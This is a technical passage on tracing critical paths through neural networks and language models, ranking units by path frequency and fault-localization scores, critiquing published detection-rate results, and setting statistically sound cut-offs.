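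Even wide paths can leave out units that matter. In the same ImageNet network with α = 0.9, the paths contained 65.9% of the neurons, but setting all the others to zero still changed 13.2% of the predictions. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the paths contained only 17.9% of the neurons, and setting the rest to zero changed just 0.1% of the predictions. A value of α that works well for one dataset may work poorly for another, even if the network has the same design.

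Turning scores into a path also discards the differences in relevance between its units. With α = 0.9 in the example, the unit with a relevance of 0.40 and the one with 0.12 each count once. Xie and colleagues measured how much such differences can matter by dividing each path into fifths by relevance and masking one fifth at a time. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, masking the top fifth changed 97.94% of predictions, and masking the bottom fifth changed 22.64%. In a 12-layer network on the same dataset, masking the top fifth changed only 9.13%, even though masking the entire path changed every prediction. The remaining units in that network can apparently compensate for the masked ones, which masking whole paths can't reveal.

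Units with negative relevance never enter a path, which is a more serious limitation for studying vulnerability. In the attack on x₄ in the previous section, the output drops to 2.4, just below the 2.5 needed for a "yes". If C had stayed at zero instead of rising to 0.5, the output would have been 2.9, still a "yes". C's rise was therefore necessary for the attack, but C's relevance is −0.5, so no value of α can put it on the path. Catching such units would require a second count of the units with the most negative relevance.

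### Following the strongest inputs backwards

The rule of Xie and colleagues chooses the units in each layer without checking whether they are connected to the chosen units in the next. The effective path of Qiu and colleagues is a connected route. It starts at the output unit of the predicted class and keeps the fewest inputs to that unit that together supply a set share θ of its value. It then does the same for each of the units it has just kept, and so on down to the first layer. The result is a list of connections as well as units. (Qiu and colleagues then merge the paths of all images in a class by taking their union.)

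For x₃ in the small network with θ = 0.5, D is enough to explain the output because it supplies 5 of the 9, and A is enough to explain D because it supplies 3 of the 5. The effective path is therefore A–D, whereas the cumulative relevance rule selected B and D. The two selections differ because B's relevance of 6 includes 4 that went through E, which the effective path dropped at the first step.

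The same thing happens for x₄, and this reverses the ranking in the first layer.

| Method | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative relevance, α = 0.5 | ¼ | ¾ | ¾ | ¼ |
| Effective path, θ = 0.5 | ¾ | ¼ | ¾ | ¼ |

Here the relevance rule agrees better with ablation, which showed that B is critical and A is not. More generally, an effective path can miss a unit that contributes through many minor routes, because none of them is strong enough to be kept. But it shows more about how the parts of a route work together. It correctly identifies A as D's main input on three of the four inputs, which would be useful if the failure being studied spreads through D.

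The shares also multiply from layer to layer, so θ doesn't measure the share of the output that the whole path explains. If all contributions are positive, a path with θ = 0.5 is only guaranteed to carry 25% of the output after two layers, and a path with θ = 0.9 about 19% after 16 layers. The actual share can be much higher.

Extracting an effective path requires a normal forward pass and some sorting, but no training. Inactive units contribute nothing, so they are never in the smallest set of inputs needed.

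### Passing gradients back through an attack

Research on adversarial examples may benefit more from knowing how the output would react to a small change than from knowing what produced the output. *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) passes a gradient-based measure of influence from layer to layer and builds a route from the neurons that most influence the decision. Adversarial noise grows along this route. Constraining the neurons on it weakened the noise and made the network more robust, which is more direct evidence of vulnerability than a high count would be.

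The small network shows how gradients differ from contributions. For x₄, raising D or E by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, so both have a gradient of 1. D passes 1 to A, 1 to B and −1 to C, and E passes 2 to B, so the gradients are 1 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C. C is inactive on x₄ and has a relevance of zero, but its gradient is negative because raising it would lower the output.

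An inactive unit on a gradient-based path may therefore be a real weak point, whereas on a path meant to explain the original answer it would be a mistake. It isn't always a weak point, because a slight change to the image won't activate C if the sum going into its ReLU is far below zero, however large C's gradient. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so they are not a reliable guide to what happens when a memory fault pushes a unit up to 100.

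### Routes through a language model

Language models need a somewhat different approach because their units don't form a simple chain from input to output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In every layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to this vector, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately and adds the result to its vector.

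Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, represent this as a graph. Its nodes are the token vectors at each layer, and its edges are the operations that connect them. Each vector *y* is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_m$, and the importance of each one depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{prox}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{prox}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{prox}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

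The double bars again mean the sum of absolute values. For example, if (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 1), their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The third vector lowers the first number from 4 to 3, but it scores zero because it points away from the result. Like the cumulative relevance rule, this measure ignores units that work against the outcome.

The algorithm extracts a route by starting from the final vector of the last token, keeping every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold τ, moving to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeating. This takes a single forward pass. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of one task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching. Patching, which Bayat Makou and colleagues also used, replaces signals with those from a contrasting prompt and needs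 a separate run for each replacement.

Some of the speed comes from simplifying the problem. The method treats the attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each token, as fixed, so it traces what a head copied but not why the head copied from that token. If an attack works by redirecting a head's attention, the path may include the head but leave out the units that redirected it. The method also measures an edge's importance only relative to the next vector, so an edge can be important to a node that matters little to the final answer.

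A unit's size also affects its score. Feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads because the method splits the attention block into heads but keeps the feed-forward block whole. A count that ranked both together could put feed-forward blocks first simply because they are bigger. Separate thresholds would be a natural solution, but Ferrando and Voita did not try them.

### Which heads appear on the routes

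Ferrando and Voita counted how often each attention head appeared on the routes, which they called its path frequency. They began with GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John in the previous section. Earlier research had already found most of the frequent heads by patching, but some others also had a frequency near 1. These extra heads dropped out of the results when Ferrando and Voita compared the counts with those from sentences with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. The extra heads apparently perform general functions that both kinds of sentence require.

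The choice of contrast also matters in a second task, where the model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier research had used sentences with a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast, but the heads that were important for the task were equally important for those sentences. This makes sense, since the model still has to avoid 00. When the starting year ended in 00, the heads that compare numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita present this dependence on the contrast as a weakness of patching, but comparing path frequencies has the same weakness.

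They then looked for heads that are important in general, using 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text and Llama 2-7B (2023). Heads that mainly copy information from the previous token were nearly always by far the most important in their layers. A head qualified if it took more than half of its information from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Another important group, in the lower layers, combines the pieces of a word that the model has split into several tokens. These heads matter only for the later pieces of a word, so their path frequency depends on how many long or unusual words the dataset contains.

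Other heads specialise in a subject. Ferrando and Voita measured the average importance of each head on program code, non-English text, and addition and subtraction problems. The heads for code, addition and foreign languages differed, and some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary text. The heads for addition and subtraction largely overlapped, but several were important for only one of the two. They found no heads for individual foreign languages, possibly because the training data contained too little of each.

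Ferrando and Voita also used the model's weights to analyse which tokens some of the specialised heads make more likely. They found that heads for code promote programming terms, and that heads for foreign languages promote tokens from several languages other than English. Because this analysis doesn't use the routes, it is independent evidence that the specialisation found by counting is real.

These results suggest that a unit can be important even if its frequency is low. The addition heads would rank near the bottom in a count over ordinary text, but damaging them could still ruin the model's arithmetic.

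A few routes contain hardly any heads. At the first full stop in a text, the token's vector passes through most of Llama 2's layers almost unchanged, and for later tokens it works like the marker that opens a text. This happens even if the full stop belongs to an abbreviation such as "St." Inputs that end at such a token would lower the frequency of nearly every head.

### How the methods compare

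Methods based on contribution or relevance are safer than learned gates for counting which units produced the network's answers, and they aren't necessarily slower. Path sizes come from different networks and settings, so they show only roughly how selective each method is.

| Method | Units | Training needed? | Can inactive units enter? | Path size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | Channels | Yes, 30 steps per image | Yes, about 8% of the top tenth in one test | 13.5% of channels in VGG-16 |
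| Contribution ranking | Neurons | No | No | Chosen in advance, e.g. 10% |
| Cumulative relevance | Neurons | No | No | 9 to 41% of each layer at α = 0.7 |
| Effective path | Neurons and connections | No | No | Depends on θ |
| Critical attacking route | Neurons | No | Yes, if the score is the gradient alone | The most influential neurons in each layer |
| Information flow routes | Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | No | No, a zero contribution scores zero | Depends on τ and the token |

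## Combining the paths into a score for each unit

Once every input has a path, the results fit into a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Each cell can hold either the unit's attribution score or a one or zero showing whether the unit is on the path. Ranking the units requires reducing each column to a single number. Here are four ways to do that for the small network from the first section, using its four inputs and the cumulative relevance rule.

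| Unit | On any path? | Path frequency | Mean relevance | Median relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | ¼ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | Yes | ¾ | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| C | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Yes | ¾ | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| E | Yes | ¼ | 3.5 | 3 |

Path frequency makes D look three times as important as E, but D's mean relevance is only about 20% higher. The two measures differ because path frequency ignores how far ahead a unit is. On two of the three inputs where D was ahead, its relevance was only one point higher than E's, but D was counted as on the path and E was not.

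### Unions

The union of a set of paths contains every unit that is on at least one of them. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) uses unions to detect adversarial images while a network is running. It traces a path for each training image that the network classifies correctly, much as in the effective path method, and takes the union of the paths in each class to form a "class path". It then compares each new image's path with the class path for the predicted class, and a small learned classifier uses the overlap to classify the image as adversarial or not.

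Class paths differ enough for this to be plausible. The paths of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes in AlexNet, an early image network, were 36.2% similar on average. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 61.2%, which Gan and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10's classes being more alike. Unions are also easy to update, because a new training image can only add units.

But that is also why a union makes a poor ranking. It gives every unit one of two values, and a single odd image can add units that no later image will remove. If the inputs are independent, a unit with path frequency *f* is in the union of N paths with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^N. A unit on 1% of paths has a 63% chance of being included after 100 inputs and is almost certain to be included after 1,000. Once included, it has the same value as a unit on every path.

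Gan and colleagues report that a class path starts to saturate at around 100 images, and that adding more images does not fill it completely. This suggests that 100 images are enough to find common units, but they can easily miss rare ones. A unit on one path in a thousand has a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 images and a 63% chance in the first 1,000.

For detecting attacks, taking the union of the paths is partly an advantage, since an unusual but legitimate image shouldn't raise an alarm. But it leaves an attacker some room, because a unit that was on the path for one strange training image counts as normal from then on. Taking the intersection, which keeps only the units on every path, is too strict. A unit on 99% of paths has only a 37% chance of being on all of 100 paths.

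### Means and medians

Averaging the attribution scores keeps the information that a path discards, but a few extreme inputs can dominate the average. A unit that scores 500 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest has the same mean as a unit that scores 5 every time. The relevance scores for an input also sum to its output, so inputs with large outputs count more unless one first divides the scores by the output. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a unit that scores +5 on half of the inputs and −5 on the other half has the same mean as a unit that always scores 0.

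*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool for seeing how attacks pass through an image network, uses medians because they are less sensitive to extreme values. For each image, it records the highest activation anywhere in a channel's output map, and the channel's importance is the median of these values over a set of images. The sets are ordinary images of the original class, ordinary images of the class the attack aims for, and successfully attacked images at each of ten attack strengths. This measures activity rather than attribution, but it raises the same question of how to combine the images.

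Das and colleagues also take the median strength of each connection. They argue that simple counting could be biased towards one set because the sets differ in size. This is a good objection to raw counts but not to path frequency, which already divides by the number of inputs. Neither the median nor path frequency corrects for an uneven mix of classes within a set.

A more serious drawback for finding weak points is that the median can miss anything that happens on fewer than half of the inputs. A unit that contributes heavily to 40% of the outputs and nothing to the others has a median of zero. Its path frequency could be 0.4, which at least shows that the unit is worth examining.

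Bluff finds the channels an attack excites by subtracting their median activation on ordinary images from their median activation on attacked ones. This can hide large changes. For example, if a channel's activations on three images are 0, 5 and 10, and an attack changes them to 10, 0 and 5, the median stays at 5 and the difference is zero, even though every activation changed by at least 5. The sensitivity measure of Zhang and colleagues compares each image with its own attacked version, and would give an average change of 6.7.

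### Selecting the paths together

All of these methods assume that the paths are separate observations that can be combined afterwards. This causes problems when several units do nearly the same job. An extended version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* gives an example from a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. For one picture of a deer, the search for the smallest sufficient set of channels had two almost equally good answers. Each contained a different channel that detected a deer's head, so chance largely determined which of the two channels ended up on the path.

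Counting paths splits the credit between interchangeable units. Suppose units U and V are interchangeable and each of 100 inputs needs one of them. If the search picks between them at random, each will be on about 50 paths, and a less important unit on 60 paths will outrank both.

One solution is to select the paths jointly, with a penalty for differences between them. The extended paper does this by minimising

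$$\sum_i \Big[ \big(p(x_i) - p(x_i; F_i)\big)^2 + \lambda |F_i| \Big] + \gamma \sum_{i,j} d(F_i, F_j)$$

where $F_i$ is the set of channels selected for input $x_i$, $p(x_i)$ is the network's prediction, and $p(x_i; F_i)$ is the prediction using only those channels. The number λ sets the cost of each channel, and γ sets the cost of the distance *d* between two paths. In practice, solving for all the paths at once made it difficult to preserve every predicted label. The researchers therefore selected one path first, then selected each later path with a penalty for departing from the earlier ones.

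In the example, this could put U on all 100 paths and V on none. The credit is no longer split, but U's lead over V is arbitrary, because starting from a different input could reverse it. Agreement between the paths is also no longer independent evidence that a unit matters, because a high enough γ makes the paths agree whatever the network does. If some inputs are attacked and others are clean, the penalty pulls the two groups' paths together and may hide a real difference. The researchers accept this because they want to avoid overestimating the difference, and their tool is for comparing anywhere from a few to a few dozen images, not for ranking units over a dataset.

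The original version of the paper gives another reason to treat inputs as a group. An expert who advised on the tool remarked that the path for a photograph of a panda's face will probably not include the unit that detects a panda's body, though that unit is very important for recognising pandas. The expert therefore wanted a common path for a whole set of images. Such a path may describe the class well without describing what the network did on any one image.

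### Comparing failing and passing paths

High scores from any of these methods can still be useless for locating errors. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) makes the related point that units attributed on nearly every input of a class provide little information about how those inputs differ.

Software debugging has a number of formulas for comparing failing paths with passing ones. Let $e_f$ and $e_p$ be the number of failing and passing paths that contain a unit, and let F and P be the total number of failing and passing inputs. Hashemifar and colleagues use three suspiciousness scores:

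$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{e_f/F}{e_f/F + e_p/P} \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{F\,(e_f+e_p)}} \qquad \text{Barinel} = \frac{e_f}{e_f+e_p}$$

Barinel is the share of a unit's paths that are failing. Tarantula is the same share, adjusted for the different numbers of failing and passing inputs, so a unit that is equally common on both gets ½. Ochiai multiplies Barinel by the share of all failing paths that contain the unit, then takes the square root, so units that account for many of the failures score higher.

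This is how the formulas rank three units in a dataset with 100 failing and 900 passing inputs:

| Unit | Failing paths | Passing paths | All paths | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 95 | 855 | 950 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| *b* | 40 | 9 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| *c* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Plain counting ranks *a* first by a wide margin, even though *a* is equally common on both kinds of path. Tarantula and Barinel rank *c* first based on only two inputs. Ochiai ranks *b* first, which seems the best unit to examine first.

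The perfect score of *c* could easily be luck. If a unit is on two paths chosen at random from these 1,000, the chance that both are failing ones is about 1%, so a network with 10,000 such units would have about 99 with perfect scores by chance. A simple remedy is to add a few imaginary inputs to every unit's counts, with the same proportions of failing and passing inputs as the dataset. With one extra failing path and nine extra passing ones, the Barinel scores become 0.10 for *a*, 0.69 for *b* and 0.25 for *c*.

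Tarantula and Barinel don't just happen to agree here. Both can be written in terms of the ratio of passing to failing paths:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{F}{P}\cdot\frac{e_p}{e_f}} \qquad \text{Barinel} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{e_p}{e_f}}$$

F and P are the same for every unit, so the two formulas always rank the units in the same order, and using both doesn't provide an additional check on the ranking.

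Ochiai ranks *b* first, but this depends on the number of passing inputs. Suppose we keep only 100 of the 900 passing inputs, and each unit stays on the same share of their paths. Then *a* is on 95 passing paths and *b* is on one, and their Ochiai scores are 0.69 and 0.62. Ochiai now ranks *a* first, even though *a* has nothing to do with the failures. People often balance their datasets in this way, which can change the unit that Ochiai ranks first but doesn't change Tarantula's scores.

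Eniser and colleagues also use a formula called D\*, which is $e_f^3 / (e_p + F - e_f)$ with their chosen exponent of 3. For the units in the table, it gives *a* a score of about 997 and *b* about 928, so *a* ranks first. With an exponent of 2, *b* would rank first, with a score of 23 against 10 for *a*.

Debugging research offers limited help in choosing among these formulas. For ordinary programs, *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization* found that Ochiai, applied to records of control flow, seemed the best of the options it assessed. But a program's bug is in a particular place, so one can check whether the top-ranked lines contain it, which isn't possible when a network misclassifies a photograph.

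### Testing suspicious neurons with new images

Eniser and colleagues have no known fault to check their list against, so they test it indirectly. They slightly change images that the network classifies correctly, making the listed neurons more active, and see whether the network misclassifies the changed images. For each image, they average the listed neurons' gradients with respect to each pixel and use that average to shift the pixel by at most 10% of its range.

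They tried this on six small networks, three for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and three for CIFAR-10. As a control, they also changed images to excite randomly chosen neurons, which they spread across the layers in a similar way to the suspicious ones. These are the accuracies on the changed images for lists of ten neurons:

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
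| First MNIST network | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| First CIFAR-10 network | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

All three formulas beat the random neurons on the MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula and Ochiai also beat them, but D\* was no better than chance. Each accuracy for a formula comes from only 100 images, but the advantages over random neurons are large. Tarantula's advantage on CIFAR-10 is partly due to larger changes to the images, about 32% more in total than for random neurons. Ochiai's images changed slightly less than the random ones, so its advantage is harder to attribute to the size of the changes.

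Eniser and colleagues attribute D\*'s failure to its preference for neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final decision. The formula may also be a cause, because its ranking can change with the share of inputs that fail. A unit like *a* is on 95% of both failing and passing paths, while one like *b* is on 40% of failing paths and 1% of passing ones. D\* scores *b* about twice as high as *a* when 4% of inputs fail, but *a* nearly four times as high as *b* when 30% fail. The MNIST networks misclassify about 4% of the test images, and the CIFAR-10 networks 24 to 30%, so on CIFAR-10 D\* may have listed neurons that are active on almost every input.

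### Testing suspicious paths

Hashemifar and colleagues' method, NP-SBFL, extends this approach from active neurons to paths. They select each image's critical neurons by cumulative relevance, with α = 0.7, and score them by their counts on failing and passing images. The *k* most suspicious neurons from each layer form the suspected faulty path. They count separately for each class, which reduces the problem of uneven classes.

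Exciting a whole path is harder than exciting a few neurons, because a change that activates a neuron in a late layer can deactivate one in an earlier layer. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore work through the network one layer at a time. At layer L they change the image to reduce

$$\text{loss}_L = -t_L + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \big( -t_l + |t_L - t_l| \big)$$

where $t_l$ is the activation of the target neurons in layer *l*. The first term raises the activation in the current layer, and the others keep the earlier layers active at a similar level. Hashemifar and colleagues call this multi-stage gradient ascent. They compare it with a simpler variant of NP-SBFL that excites all the neurons in one stage, and with their own rerun of DeepFault.

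The NP-SBFL experiments used networks of the same sizes as Eniser and colleagues, with between 18,680 and 1.25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each network was tested with three list sizes, ranging from 1 to 10 neurons per layer on MNIST and from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-10. In the main result, multi-stage NP-SBFL with Tarantula had an average "fault detection rate" of 96.75% (93.7% on MNIST and 99.8% on CIFAR-10), compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai and 60.61% for the simpler variant with Ochiai.

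### What the detection rate measures

A fault detection rate of 96.75% sounds as if the method found nearly all the faults, but it doesn't mean that. Hashemifar and colleagues describe it in one place as the number of misclassified images divided by the number of all images. That can't be right either, because some rates are 100% for networks that still classified about half of the images correctly. The figures only make sense as the share of misclassified synthetic images that activate the suspected path. This makes it important to know how many of all the synthetic images activate the path, which they also report. Averaging over the networks and list sizes gives:

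| Method | Misclassified images that activate the path | All synthetic images that activate the path |
|---|---|---|
| NP-SBFL, multi-stage, Tarantula | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| DeepFault, Ochiai | 89.9% | 86.8% |
| NP-SBFL, one stage, Ochiai | 60.6% | 61.1% |

The suspected path is as common among all the synthetic images as among the misclassified ones. The detection rate therefore mostly measures how well the image generator activates its targets. DeepFault even gets 100% on the third CIFAR-10 network, where fewer than 1% of its synthetic images fooled the network. The two variants of NP-SBFL use the same procedure to select neurons and differ only in how they change the images, so the large gap between them can't be evidence of better fault localization. (With Tarantula, the one-stage variant averages 66.9%.)

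Long lists also make high rates easy to get. A path seems to count as active if, in every layer, at least one of its listed neurons is active. One of the MNIST networks has eight layers of 20 neurons, so a list of ten per layer contains half the network. If each listed neuron were active on half of the images, independently of the others, the path would be active on 99% of them. Every method Hashemifar and colleagues tried scored above 99.9% on all the MNIST networks at this list size.

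They also report correlations of 0.90 to 1 between activating the suspected paths and failed tests, but they calculated these between the two columns in the table above, across networks and list sizes. A path that is active on most of the images will usually be active on most of the misclassified ones too.

About 67% of the images changed by multi-stage NP-SBFL with Tarantula were misclassified, compared with about 28% for DeepFault with Ochiai. But on MNIST, NP-SBFL also changed the images more, with an average Euclidean distance from the originals 1.4 to 2 times as large as DeepFault's. DeepFault also did much worse in the rerun than in the original experiments. For one neuron chosen by Ochiai in the first MNIST network, the network correctly classified 53.7% of the changed images, compared with 16% in the original experiment. Some difference is unsurprising because the networks were trained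 separately and the original figure came from only 100 images, but it makes NP-SBFL's lead harder to interpret.

Hashemifar and colleagues did not test random paths as a control, so we can't tell whether the suspicious paths are special or whether exciting almost any path this strongly would cause errors.

With the usual counts, Tarantula and Barinel always rank units in the same order, so they should pick the same neurons, apart from ties. The result for the winning formula is therefore also odd, because in NP-SBFL Barinel picked the same neurons as Ochiai while Tarantula picked different ones, especially in the convolutional networks. Tarantula and Barinel do agree in the rerun of DeepFault, where their accuracies are identical for every network and list size.

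A possible explanation is that the pseudocode in one version of the paper updates a neuron's counts only on inputs where that neuron is critical, although the accompanying text says that the method also counts inputs that do not cover it. Critical neurons are always active in a ReLU network, so the two counts of inputs on which the neuron is inactive stay at zero. F and P in the formulas therefore equal the neuron's own $e_f$ and $e_p$. Ochiai becomes the square root of Barinel, which explains why they agree. Tarantula gives ½ to every neuron that was critical on at least one failing and one passing input, so *a* and *b* get the same score.

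If the code does the same, the best variant of NP-SBFL leaves most neurons tied, and its lists depend largely on how the code breaks ties. It would then be close to the missing random control, and its success would reflect the image generator more than the neurons. But this doesn't explain why Ochiai and Barinel, which have nearly identical accuracies in NP-SBFL, sometimes have very different detection rates, since identical lists shouldn't produce such differences.

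Tests on four other image datasets had no baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the misclassified images activated the suspected path less often (73.5%) than the synthetic images as a whole (80.2%).

This kind of experiment takes pictures that the network got right and alters them until particular neurons are highly active. If the network then makes a mistake on these synthetic images, this shows that a change to the image that excites those neurons can cause an error. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the same neurons caused the natural errors used to make the list, because the altered pixels also affect many other neurons, and a neuron that is essential for correct answers may cause errors when its activation is far too high.

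Random neurons are a useful but fairly weak control, since many of them may have little influence. A more convincing control would excite neurons that appear on passing paths as often as the suspicious ones and have similar attribution scores, but are not suspicious. If the resulting images fooled the network just as often with equally large changes, the suspiciousness formula would have added nothing beyond finding influential neurons.

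## Setting the cut-offs and checking that the list repeats

A list of frequent or suspicious units depends on two cut-offs. The path cut-off determines which units are included in each input's path, and the list cut-off sets the score a unit needs across the whole dataset to count as vulnerable. The analyst chooses both, and changing either one can change the list even if the network and the data stay the same.

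### How α can reverse a ranking

The earlier example of the cumulative relevance rule used a layer whose five units had relevances of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, with an output of 1. Suppose every input produces these five relevances, but not always in the same units. Unit G always ranks third, with 0.15. Unit H ranks first, with 0.40, on 30% of inputs and fourth, with 0.12, on the rest.

| α | Units kept per input | Path frequency of G | Path frequency of H |
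|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

H ranks first at α = 0.5, G ranks first at 0.7, and they tie at 0.9. All three rankings are correct. H has the higher mean relevance (0.204 against 0.15), but G has the higher relevance on most inputs. Someone who saw only the list for α = 0.7 couldn't know that G is missing from the list at 0.6.

It's therefore best to report the ranking over a range of α, such as 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. This takes little extra work because the relevance scores don't depend on α and only the sorting and counting have to be repeated. A unit that ranks high throughout the range is a safer choice than one that ranks high at a single setting.

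Averaging a unit's path frequency over values of α replaces the choice of a single α with the choice of a range, which can also change the ranking. H has a higher average than G from 0 to 1 (44% to 35%), but a lower one from 0.5 to 0.9 (47.5% to 62.5%).

Requiring a unit to be on the path at every α doesn't help either. Parekh (2026) explains why in *CIRCUS*, using graphs that trace how a language model completes a single prompt. Parekh prunes each graph with several cut-offs and counts how many pruned versions contain each connection. If every looser setting keeps everything that the stricter ones keep, the connections found in all versions are just those in the strictest version. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three such settings on Gemma-2-2B. Raising α also only adds units, so the units on the path at every α from 0.5 to 0.9 are just those on the path at 0.5.

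Parekh's solution is to use separate cut-offs for nodes and connections and loosen one while tightening the other. With nine settings of this kind, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 of the 50 prompts. This wouldn't work for the cumulative relevance rule, even with a different α in each layer, because the rule treats layers separately and the consensus in each layer would still be whatever the strictest α selects there. It would be more informative to change the attribution method and see which units stay on the list.

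### Bigger lists overlap more

The Jaccard index is a natural way to compare lists, but it rises with their size even if the lists are random. If two random lists each contain a share *s* of all units, their index is about

$$J \approx \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

Random lists would have an average index of 0.5% if each contained 1% of the units, 5% if each contained 10%, and 82% if each contained 90%. At α = 1, Xie and colleagues found that paths from different classes had an average index of 97.9%, but these paths contained 98.8% of the neurons, and random sets of that size would have had an index of about 97.6%.

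A low index can also be well above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares lists of neurons that help to detect text written by different AI models. The average index was only 0.073, but this is about 24 times the 0.003 expected from random lists of the same sizes.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a good way to check whether a result depends on the cut-off. Its main claim is that tasks from the same domain share more of their top-ranked neurons than tasks from different domains. The original lists contained the top 0.1% of positively attributed neurons, and the researchers repeated the comparison with longer lists. At each length, they shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. The real difference was far outside the chance range at every length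 (p < 0.0001), although it became less pronounced as the lists grew.

### How many units could make the list by luck?

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and a worthless attribution method puts 50 random ones on the path of each of 200 inputs. Each unit then has a 5% chance of being on any given path. Its count has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. The chance that a particular unit reaches a count of 20 is

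$$P(\text{count} \ge 20) = \sum_{k=20}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{200-k} \approx 0.0027$$

With 1,000 units, we should expect between two and three to reach 20 by luck.

| List cut-off | Share of paths | Units expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5% | 78 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 12.5% | 0.03 |

The exact formula is better than a bell-curve approximation for the counts. A count of 20 is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and under a bell curve we would expect only 0.6 units to reach 20.

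Clearing this baseline means little in a large dataset. With 20,000 inputs, the mean count is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only 31, so a unit on 5.5% of paths is more than three standard deviations above the mean. That count is unlikely to be due to luck, but the unit is only slightly more common than the average unit, which is on 5% of paths.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 200 inputs are really 20 short video clips with ten nearly identical frames each, and all the frames of a clip have the same path. A unit reaches a count of 20 if it is on the paths of just two clips. The chance of that is 26%, so about 264 units instead of three would make the list by luck.

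Real units also aren't interchangeable. General-purpose units and units in narrow layers can easily exceed a random-path baseline even if they are unrelated to the failure. Units also tend to appear on paths together. This doesn't change the average number of units that pass the cut-off by chance, but it does make that number vary more, so most random datasets might have none and a few might have dozens.

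### Shuffling the failure labels

If the inputs are divided into failing and passing ones, shuffling those labels gives a better baseline than generating random paths. The analyst keeps every path as it is, randomly reassigns the "failing" and "passing" labels, and recalculates every unit's suspiciousness score. After repeating this 1,000 times and recording the highest score each time, the analyst lists only the units whose real scores exceed 95% of those maximums. If the labels are unrelated to the paths, the chance of listing at least one unit is about 5%.

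Shuffling keeps the general-purpose units, the differences between layers and the links between units, and removes only the connection between paths and failures. In the previous section's example, with 100 failing and 900 passing inputs, unit *a* was on 95 failing paths and 855 passing ones. After shuffling, it would still be on about 95 failing paths, so its real score would look ordinary. Unit *b* was on 49 paths, 40 of them failing, and after shuffling only about five of them would be failing.

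The test also shows when a score is unreliable for rare units. With 10,000 rare units like *c*, at least one would get a perfect Barinel score in almost every shuffle, so no unit's real score could exceed the highest shuffled score. The analyst would then have reason to use Ochiai or add imaginary inputs to the counts.

The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. If some classes fail more often than others, the analyst should shuffle labels within each class. Frames from the same clip should still share a label after shuffling, where possible. For pairs of clean and attacked inputs, shuffling means swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs. Shuffling doesn't work for hardware-fault studies that use counts from typical inputs, because those inputs have no failure labels.

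### Stability selection

A different way to set the list cut-off is to check which units return to the list when the data change. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed a general version of this for statistical methods that pick a few important variables out of many. Applied to path counts, it has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the inputs.
2. Calculate each unit's path frequency on that half and list the top *q* units.
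3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep the units that were on at least a share π of the lists.

Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections V has an upper limit:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

where *p* is the total number of units. With 1,000 units, lists of 20 and π = 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Lowering π to 0.6 raises it to 2, and lengthening the lists to 50 (with π = 0.9) raises it to about 3.1.

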